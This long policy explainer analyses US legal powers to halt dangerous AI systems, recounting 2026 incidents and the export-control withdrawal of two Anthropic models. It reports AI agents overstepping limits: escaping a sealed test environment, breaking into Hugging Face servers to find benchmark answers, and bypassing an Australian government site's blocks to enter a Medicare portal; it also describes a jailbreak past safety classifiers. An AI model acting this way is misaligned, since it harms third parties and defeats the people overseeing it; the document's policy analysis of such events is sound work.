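# Emergency powers to halt dangerous AI systems: the US president and possible global bodies

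## What is an AI warning shot, and what would it mean to halt an AI system?

Emergency powers over artificial intelligence (AI) are legal authorities that let a government, after finding that an emergency exists, stop a dangerous AI system within hours or days. A halt order stops a system's training, operation or availability to users, either temporarily or permanently. In the United States, the president or an agency acting under the president would issue the order. Proposals for a global equivalent would give this power to the United Nations, a new treaty body or an assembly representing the world's people.

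The subject was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when the US government had two models made by the company Anthropic withdrawn. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems. (An agent is an AI model that carries out many-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) Bills to create new shutdown powers followed. Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

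### Warning shots and loss of control

A warning shot is a survivable incident in which AI causes or nearly causes serious harm, and which is clear enough to prompt action. The explainer *What is a "warning shot"?* notes that some people use the term more loosely, for any AI-caused event that inspires concern. That definition is too broad to be much use in law, since a single alarming chatbot conversation would meet it.

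A developer can repair an ordinary malfunction, such as a wrong answer or an outage, without involving anyone else. In misuse, a person directs the system towards the harm. In 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own coding agent did most of the work, and in 2025 and 2026 attackers used coding agents to take private data from nine Mexican government agencies. The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* cites both cases and counts misuse as a possible source of warning shots, which it is on a broad definition. Whether a person directed the harm still matters for a halt, because the developer can close that person's account and the police can look for a suspect while everyone else goes on using the model. If nobody asked for the harm, the cause may lie in the model itself, and then every running copy shares it.

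The same essay says that a successful warning shot must leave time to respond. A severe AI-assisted pandemic might not, because the disease would overwhelm governments while AI development continued at close to its old pace. The other conditions include suddenness, surprise, public agreement that AI was the cause, and a backlash against further development rather than a rush to buy more AI for defence. Few events would meet them all, and the essay concludes that a warning shot that produces an adequate response may never come. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* is more pessimistic. It cites a study of people sceptical of AI risk, whose estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.10% to 0.25% even after a run of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

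The writer Gwern raised a more basic objection in 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had behaved erratically in public. He wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", as quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Because nothing terrible happened, one person can take the event as a warning while another dismisses it as a minor, easily patched bug. This complicates using a warning shot as a trigger (the finding or event that allows the use of an emergency power), because somebody has to draw the conclusion, and two officials reading the same logs may disagree.

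Loss of control is the narrower idea and the one closest to the purpose of a halt. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, defines it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition includes failures that people later correct. Gruetzemacher (2026) takes a stricter definition from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that a system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be difficult. An agent that escapes for a week but stops when its developer ends the run could meet RAND's definition but not the stricter one.

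The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels for loss of control. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers signs seen only in research settings or controlled tests, and level 2 begins with isolated incidents in deployed systems. But such a scale does not specify when officials should act, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

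### The incidents of 2026

The July incident began as an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main actor was a research model that the company never meant to release. Its agents found ways onto the internet and began leaving messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. They then looked for the test's answers in other companies' systems. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents declined to take part, including one that reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical".

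On 11 and 12 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for its internal messaging platform. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the intruders could also have changed the company's private source code, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already gone to the police but did not know who was behind it (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI traced the activity to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

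OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has found from its models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes it as the sort of warning shot safety advocates had long worried about. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Booth it was "an important wake-up call".

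Others interviewed for the same article made the incident sound less exceptional. An anonymous OpenAI employee said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that such test environments are notoriously insecure and that this one, which was connected to a software-download service, was never truly sealed. Khlaaf did not call the breach minor, but seemed to describe a familiar kind of security failure with a familiar remedy. As Booth pointed out, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report a critical safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

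*Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes alarm over hacking incidents turning into investment in defence, and the industry responded in roughly this way. Perrigo reported that within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cybersecurity. Many of them had also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download.

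The Medicare breach happened earlier but came to light later. On 18 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when an Australian government website repeatedly blocked its requests. The agent worked around the blocks and got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files there and wrote files to the server. Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister of Australia, gave this account at a press conference in New York (*Press conference*, 2026) and said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual.

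Ministers were angrier about OpenAI's delay in reporting the incident than about the damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't email the agency responsible until 10 September, and then used an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff first looked at the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

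Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, told reporters that "the impact of this incident is relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics, but he called the breach and the delay utterly unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). A later review by the prime minister's department, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, says the incident mattered less for its immediate cyber damage than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness, and that such incidents "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". By November the government was planning an AI safety regulator in response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Judging by these responses, the breach served as a warning shot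 in Australia, even though Marles considered its impact relatively minor.

No government had a chance to halt either incident while it was happening. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this within days, but the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not understand its cause. They repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. The company began stopping the test runs on 19 July, eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face. In the Medicare case, twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email, and an emergency power is of little use to an official who learns of the emergency that late.

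### What an order could stop

An AI system is several things in several places, and an order to "shut it down" could mean any of them.

One thing that can be halted is the training run, the long computation that produces a model or improves it. Stopping it prevents a more capable model from appearing but doesn't affect models that already exist, including the partly trained versions that developers save along the way. Training itself can also cause harm, because modern training has models practise on real tools. The agents' unauthorised messages first appeared in May during a training run. After July, OpenAI paused some of its training, and at the end of August its largest planned run of this type was still on hold.

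Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. An order could require a developer to lock the weights away or delete them, and OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind the July intrusion. These measures keep a known model out of use as long as any lock holds and no copy exists elsewhere, but the developer still has the data and methods to train another.

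Securing the developer's copy of an open-weight model achieves almost nothing, because the developer has published the model for anyone to download. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish its investigators from attackers, so the company analysed the break-in on its own hardware with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. An order to Z.ai would not have shut down that copy. Perrigo estimated that open models were three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the July attack.

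AI models run on computers, usually in a data centre. Switching off these computers is the most direct way to stop an agent in the middle of a task, and it stops everyone from using the model, including its developer. But the weights remain on disk and can be run again on other machines. A shutdown also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. By the time OpenAI began ending the test runs, its agents had taken passwords and keys from Hugging Face, which had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the credentials itself. Switching off computers may also disrupt other models and customers served by the same data centre.

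Users' access is the easiest part to stop and to restore. People reach a model through a website or an app, and other companies' software reaches it through a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. Closing both routes stops outsiders from misusing the model, but also cuts off hospitals, businesses and security teams that rely on it. The developer can still run the model privately. An order to withdraw products from the market would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion or the entry into the Medicare portal, because both involved internal models.

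### Three kinds of legal instrument

A president would need legal authority to do any of this, and three legal instruments are easy to confuse. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. It can create new powers, impose duties on private companies and set penalties. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It has legal force only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the president the relevant power, and a later president can revoke it. An emergency declaration is a formal finding by the president that an emergency exists. It makes available emergency powers that Congress has already placed in other statutes, and the president must specify which of them the government is using. The declaration alone does not oblige a company to do anything, so the reach of a declaration about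 AI depends on what those existing statutes allow.

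## What could the president order under the emergency laws that exist today?

President Donald Trump maintains that the federal government can already rein in dangerous AI with the Defense Production Act (DPA) and existing national security laws, but experts warned that nobody had tried these Cold War tools on a frontier model (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

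To compare the laws, suppose a US company has trained a model and runs it in its own data centre in Ohio. The model is breaking into hospitals' computers and deleting patient records. The company knows this but refuses to turn the model off. Its owners, staff and customers are all American. The president wants the model stopped today.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the laws that might apply to frontier AI. They concluded, in short, that the government could not track and license the whole industry without new legislation. Stopping one model is a much smaller job, so their conclusion doesn't settle the Ohio case, but several of the gaps they found matter there too.

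### The National Emergencies Act

The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring an emergency. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president decides what counts as one. The president signs a proclamation, sends it to Congress at once and publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Before using any emergency powers, the president must name the statutes that grant them, either in the proclamation or in an executive order.

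An emergency declaration can give the president well over a hundred powers contained in other laws. In 2019, for example, Trump declared an emergency at the southern border and invoked a statute that lets the Pentagon redirect military construction money, which then went into a border wall. A president can declare an emergency as soon as the declaration is drafted. On the first day of his second term, Trump declared two, one over the border and one over energy supplies.

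Declaring an AI emergency would not by itself bind any company, so the Ohio company could lawfully keep running its model after the president declared one. A declaration would let the president use other emergency powers, but Congress wrote none of them with AI models in mind.

A president could use the DPA and the grid powers without declaring a national emergency under the NEA, because those laws have their own triggers.

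### Sanctions law and the need for a foreign interest

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the law behind most US economic sanctions. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

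Jimmy Carter first used the Act in November 1979 to freeze Iranian government property after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. A sanctions order can take effect the moment the president signs it, and the Treasury gives its targets no warning because they would move their money first. Anyone who wilfully violates such an order risks up to 20 years in prison.

The Ohio company falls outside IEEPA on both counts, because the threat comes from Ohio and no foreigner has an interest in the model. Real frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, however, have foreign investors and customers. If the Ohio company had them too, and the declared threat also had a foreign source, the president might forbid the company to serve foreigners. US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, so there is some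 precedent for treating AI access this way. Even under such an order, the company could keep running the model for Americans and for itself, and the attacks on hospitals could continue.

A bolder president might argue that foreign investors have an interest in the company's servers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois. A federal appeals court sided with the government in 2002, reasoning that IEEPA covered assets from which foreigners stood to benefit, even if an American corporation legally owned them. Applying that reasoning to an AI company would be a stretch, because its shareholders have no direct claim on its machines. The threat would also still need a foreign source. IEEPA would fit much better if a foreign government's hackers had stolen the model or were directing it.

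The president could not easily use an existing emergency declaration to restrict an AI model. Executive Order 13873, from 2019, declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information technology. According to Harvard Law Review, the order is a poor fit for restricting a model because it mainly targets imports and requires officials to decide which countries or people are foreign adversaries.

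#### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA also has an exemption that could protect some AI services. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, bars the president from using the Act to block the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds, in any format. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania stopped Trump's first ban on the video app TikTok from taking effect, partly because the videos people share on the app are informational materials.

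A chatbot's answers are text and images that cross borders, so they may fall under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Partly because of this exemption, Harvard Law Review calls IEEPA an "even shakier" basis than export control law for restricting access to a model. A company suing over the government's June order has argued that the model and its outputs are exempt. The Treasury, however, reads the exemption as covering only material that exists when the parties make their deal, and a model's answer doesn't exist until a customer asks for it. The government would have an easier case against an agent than against a chatbot, because a command that deletes a hospital's records is hard to describe as a publication.

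#### What the tariff ruling implies

The U.S. Supreme Court set the most recent limit on IEEPA in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from almost every trading partner under the Act, which lets the president "regulate" importation. The Court held by six votes to three that this wording does not authorise tariffs. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the opinion centres on the distinction between the power to regulate imports, which IEEPA gives the president, and the power to tax, which the Constitution gives Congress.

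A ban on foreign dealings in an AI model would not have the same defect, since IEEPA expressly lists the power to "prohibit". The ruling is a bigger problem for a president who wants to use another old law against a domestic company. The Court refused to find a large, separate power inside a general verb, and the Ohio company's lawyers would argue that reading a shutdown power into a production law or a radio law makes the same mistake. Three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly before the executive can claim a power of vast economic importance. An order against a leading AI model might well be important enough for that doctrine to apply.

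The litigation was also slow. Trump announced the broadest of the tariffs in April 2025. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs that year but put their own decisions on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled the following year (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If courts treated a halt order the same way, even an unlawful one could stay in effect until the emergency was over.

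### The Defense Production Act and its expiry date

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the government could get steel, aluminium and other supplies from private industry. The president can use it when necessary to promote the "national defense". That phrase once meant military and atomic energy programmes, but Congress has repeatedly widened the definition, which now includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Attacks on hospitals would probably justify using the Act. Unlike IEEPA, it does not require a foreign interest, and it clearly applies to American companies at home.

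The Act's temporary powers are in force as of 5 December 2026, but they expire on 11 December unless Congress extends them again. Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The annual defence bill then moved the expiry date from January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of a stopgap budget law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), set the current date. Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress is also considering a longer overhaul, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

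The expiry date matters for a halt because the power to give companies orders is one of the temporary parts. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during the 2025 lapse, agencies could not place new priority orders, although they could arguably still place orders under priority contracts they had already signed. It is unclear whether a halt order would remain in force during a lapse, since it isn't a contract. Under a permanent provision of the Act, companies can make defence-related agreements with the president's approval and are protected from antitrust suits over them. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use this provision to agree on a pause. It would not help against the Ohio company, which has refused to stop.

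Most recent uses of the DPA have involved subsidies, which can persuade a company to build something but can't force an unwilling one to stop. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund from which the Trump administration has offered $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants.

### Demanding information from AI developers

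Joe Biden is the only president to have used the DPA to regulate frontier AI, and he used it to get information. In October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The companies had to report on their training runs, their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Commerce was collecting reports by late January 2024. The legal basis appears to have been section 705 of the DPA, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

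Critics said that the DPA was about production, "not restriction". Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that Congress wrote the Act to keep essential goods available, and that presidents had used it for tangible shortages, such as of ventilators. On this view, Biden was stretching it to cover speculative future dangers. Bullock and colleagues found the critics' case legally dubious. They replied that section 705 doesn't require an emergency, and that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection moulding. They conceded that Biden's use was unusual, because the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, while Biden wanted reports indefinitely.

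No court settled the argument. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting requirement, but Section 705 remains.

In Ohio, the government could use section 705 to demand the model's activity logs and inspect the data centre. This could show which hospitals the model had entered and where its copies were running, but the company could comply fully without shutting the model down.

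### Can a power to direct production forbid it?

Title I of the DPA authorizes two kinds of orders. One is the priority order, which requires a company to accept a contract and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Federal agencies used priority orders to get masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an emergency, Commerce's rules allow the government to demand an answer from the company within six hours.

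The government could try to stop the Ohio model by placing a priority order for all the data centre's computing power. Lawyers have already suggested using the DPA to put the government first in line for cloud computing during a crisis. Bullock and colleagues go further and suggest that the government could order a company to put other work ahead of developing a dangerous model. The Ohio company would probably answer that it doesn't sell computing power, and Commerce's rules let a business turn down an order for something it doesn't normally supply. Bullock and colleagues say this exception comes from the regulations, and so might not bind a president who acted by executive order, but they also cite a legal scholar who doubts that the statute itself covers things a company doesn't normally supply.

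The government is still exploring how far these powers go. In November 2026 defence officials considered using an emergency law, apparently the DPA, to reinstate Jensen Huang at the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, the law doesn't let the president change a private company's personnel, although an official thought it could force Nvidia to shift production.

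Allocation is the broader power. Title I lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. A data centre is a facility and running a model is a service, so this language covers the Ohio company more easily than anything in IEEPA does.

The Defense Production Act can be used to forbid production, so the critics of Biden's order were wrong if they meant that a production law can never forbid anything. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* quotes Harry Truman explaining in 1950 that the Act would let the government cut the production of non-essential civilian goods that used up critical materials. The government did this to a new technology in November 1951, when it banned the manufacture of colour television sets for the public. Commerce's current rules still provide for allocation orders that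 require a company to stop making an item or prohibit its use. The Federal Emergency Management Agency invoked allocation in April 2020 to stop exporters from shipping masks and gloves abroad without the agency's approval, although Bullock and colleagues write that the government has not used it since the Cold War.

In both cases the government stopped one use of scarce resources to save them for another. It wanted materials and engineers for the Korean War, and masks for American hospitals. In Ohio it would stop the model because the model is dangerous, and any resources saved would be incidental. Commerce's rules generally reserve allocation for cases where priority orders can't meet a defence need or would badly disrupt the rest of the economy. The president might therefore say the government needs the Ohio chips to help rebuild the hospitals' systems. That would bring the order closer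 to the Act's purpose, but a judge might see it as a pretext.

The president's best argument is that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. An attack already under way on hospitals is also far less speculative than the dangers Mehra objected to. The company's best argument is that "allocate" means to share out, and that after the tariff ruling a court should not read a general safety power into the word. Bullock and colleagues call the use of Title I to restrict AI development "unprecedentedly aggressive" and think it unlikely. Title I is still the strongest existing power for the Ohio case, though I would not expect a court to uphold such an order without a plausible shortage to justify it.

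Even a valid order might not work straight away. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the government would probably have to ask a federal court for an injunction, which could take hours or days.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lawyers often call section 606 after its number in the US Code, gives the president separate powers over radio and wire communications. At first, it seems to let the president shut down the internet.

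The radio power lets the president close radio stations or have the government take them over after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. Bullock and colleagues note that the law also mentions electronic "devices", which might include computers and servers, since all computers give off weak radio waves. But they think the power is unlikely to be used for AI oversight. One good reason for doubt is that the president may close a device only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", and AI chips are not. Congress added that language in 1951, when officials feared that enemy bombers would steer by American radio signals.

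The power over wires is more promising, because data centres connect to the internet by cable. It lets the president close any "facility or station for wire communication", and the Act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services incidental to sending messages. A president could argue that this covers the data centre's internet connection, and cutting that connection would stop the model from reaching the hospitals. But the president must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. A domestic company's malfunctioning model doesn't meet that condition unless a foreign state is behind the attack.

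The president could use either power quickly because the statute requires no hearing or waiting period. Three days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Franklin Roosevelt used section 706 to let a wartime board take over or close radio stations. No president has used that section to shut down computers.

### Emergency powers over the electric grid

A data centre needs a great deal of electricity, and the federal government has two emergency powers over the companies that supply it. Neither depends on the NEA. (Cutting the supply may not stop the computers at once, because data centres have batteries and generators.)

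The older power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It lets the energy secretary issue orders without notice or a hearing after finding an emergency caused by a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes". In May 2025, days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department used this power to keep it open, then renewed the order repeatedly. The speed and broad grounds would suit an AI emergency, but the secretary may order only the connection of facilities and the generation, delivery or transmission of power, all of which serve to supply electricity. The secretary might send power elsewhere during a real shortage and leave less for Ohio, but the law gives no direct authority to disconnect a customer for misusing its computers.

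Congress created the newer power, section 215A, in 2015. The president must first find in writing that a "grid security emergency" exists or is imminent. Qualifying causes include physical attacks, solar storms and malicious electronic acts that threaten the reliability of important parts of the grid. The energy secretary may then order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect or restore that reliability. The orders can bind the users of critical grid equipment as well as its owners and operators. They last up to 15 days unless the president renews the finding. No president appears to have used this power.

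Section 215A doesn't apply to the Ohio model as long as its victims are only hospitals. If the model went on to interfere with the systems that power companies use to balance supply and demand, the secretary could order the local utility to cut off the data centre, and might be able to order the data centre itself to shut down as a user of the grid. The company could object that the law requires a "malicious act", and that nobody told the model to attack anything. A court would probably reject that argument rather than leave the grid undefended, but Congress wrote the phrase with human attackers in mind, and in a loss of control there may be no human attacker.

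### The Ohio company under each law

The table applies each emergency law to an all-American company whose model is harming hospitals. In that case, a president who wanted to rely on a statute would probably issue an allocation order under the DPA and go to court the same day to enforce it. If the company had foreign customers, IEEPA or export controls, which the government used in June, would be more attractive. A president might also order the shutdown without relying on any statute, but the legal basis would be much weaker.

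| Law | Trigger | Most useful order | Would it stop the Ohio model? | Speed | Past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEA | President declares an emergency | None; it unlocks powers in other statutes | No | Same day | Border and energy emergencies |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a threat substantially from abroad | Ban on dealings that involve a foreign interest | No; both the threat and the company are domestic | Immediate | Sanctions since 1979; the Supreme Court rejected its use for tariffs |
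| DPA information demand* | Need for information to carry out the Act | Hand over records or allow an inspection | No, but it could reveal what the model is doing | Days or longer | Industry surveys; Biden's AI reports |
| DPA priority order* | National defence need | Serve the government first | Doubtful; the company doesn't sell computing power | Answer due in as little as six hours | Masks and ventilators |
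| DPA allocation* | National defence need, normally with a shortage | Stop or redirect the use of a facility | Possibly; this is the strongest option, but courts have not tested it on AI | Same day to issue; longer if a court must enforce it | Colour television ban; limits on mask exports |
| Section 706, radio | Proclaimed war, disaster or other national emergency | Close a radio station or navigational device | Almost certainly not | Same day | Second World War |
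| Section 706, wires | Proclaimed state or threat of war | Close a wire communication facility | No, unless a foreign state is behind the attack | Same day | Never against computers |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy secretary finds an electricity emergency | Generate or deliver power | No; it gives no direct power to disconnect a customer | Same day | Keeping power plants open |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | President finds a grid security emergency | Measures to protect the grid, which could include a disconnection | No, unless the model also threatens the grid | Same day | None known |

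*These powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them.

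## What happened when the US government ordered two AI models withdrawn?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two frontier models worldwide because of a letter from the US Commerce Department. The department relied on export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. It did not declare an emergency or use any of the emergency laws compared above. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), says the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

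### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately tuned these classifiers to block many harmless requests as well.

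Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to express concern, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

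The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply.

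Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals, including those in the US, but not to Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed, for example, a French student in Boston. The only sure way to comply was to cut off everyone. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

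Less than two days had passed since Jassy's call. R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse where inspectors can count serial numbers. Here, Anthropic's control of its own servers served as the chokepoint, and no inspector had to visit. But the speed depended on Anthropic's willingness to obey an order it disagreed with.

### Two accounts of the risk

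David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, gave the government's side on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

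Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

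Amazon's report included one case in which Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable did not keep this ability out of China. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

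Anthropic has the better public evidence about the reported technique, because it named the models that could do the same thing and others can repeat the test. But the company was judging its own product, and its comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do. Officials may have worried about what a determined attacker could get it to do with more time. They had two days to decide, and the underlying model was the most capable hacking tool any company had released.

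Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the order, which treated the original safeguards as inadequate, unless officials thought even extraordinarily strong safeguards were not enough for a model like this.

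Nobody had set a standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. Both statements could be true, since the company had said at launch that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

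Officials also gave different reasons for the order, which implied different ways of ending it. Sacks wanted Fable patched. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Lutnick's letter cited the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. A patch to Fable would not harden the government's systems. A jailbreak of Fable also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to trusted partners.

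Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting, which a judge struck down in August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials may have acted in good faith, but they could not easily show it without a published standard.

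### How the halt ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026), and the two sides continued to talk almost daily. Meanwhile, the company trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming.

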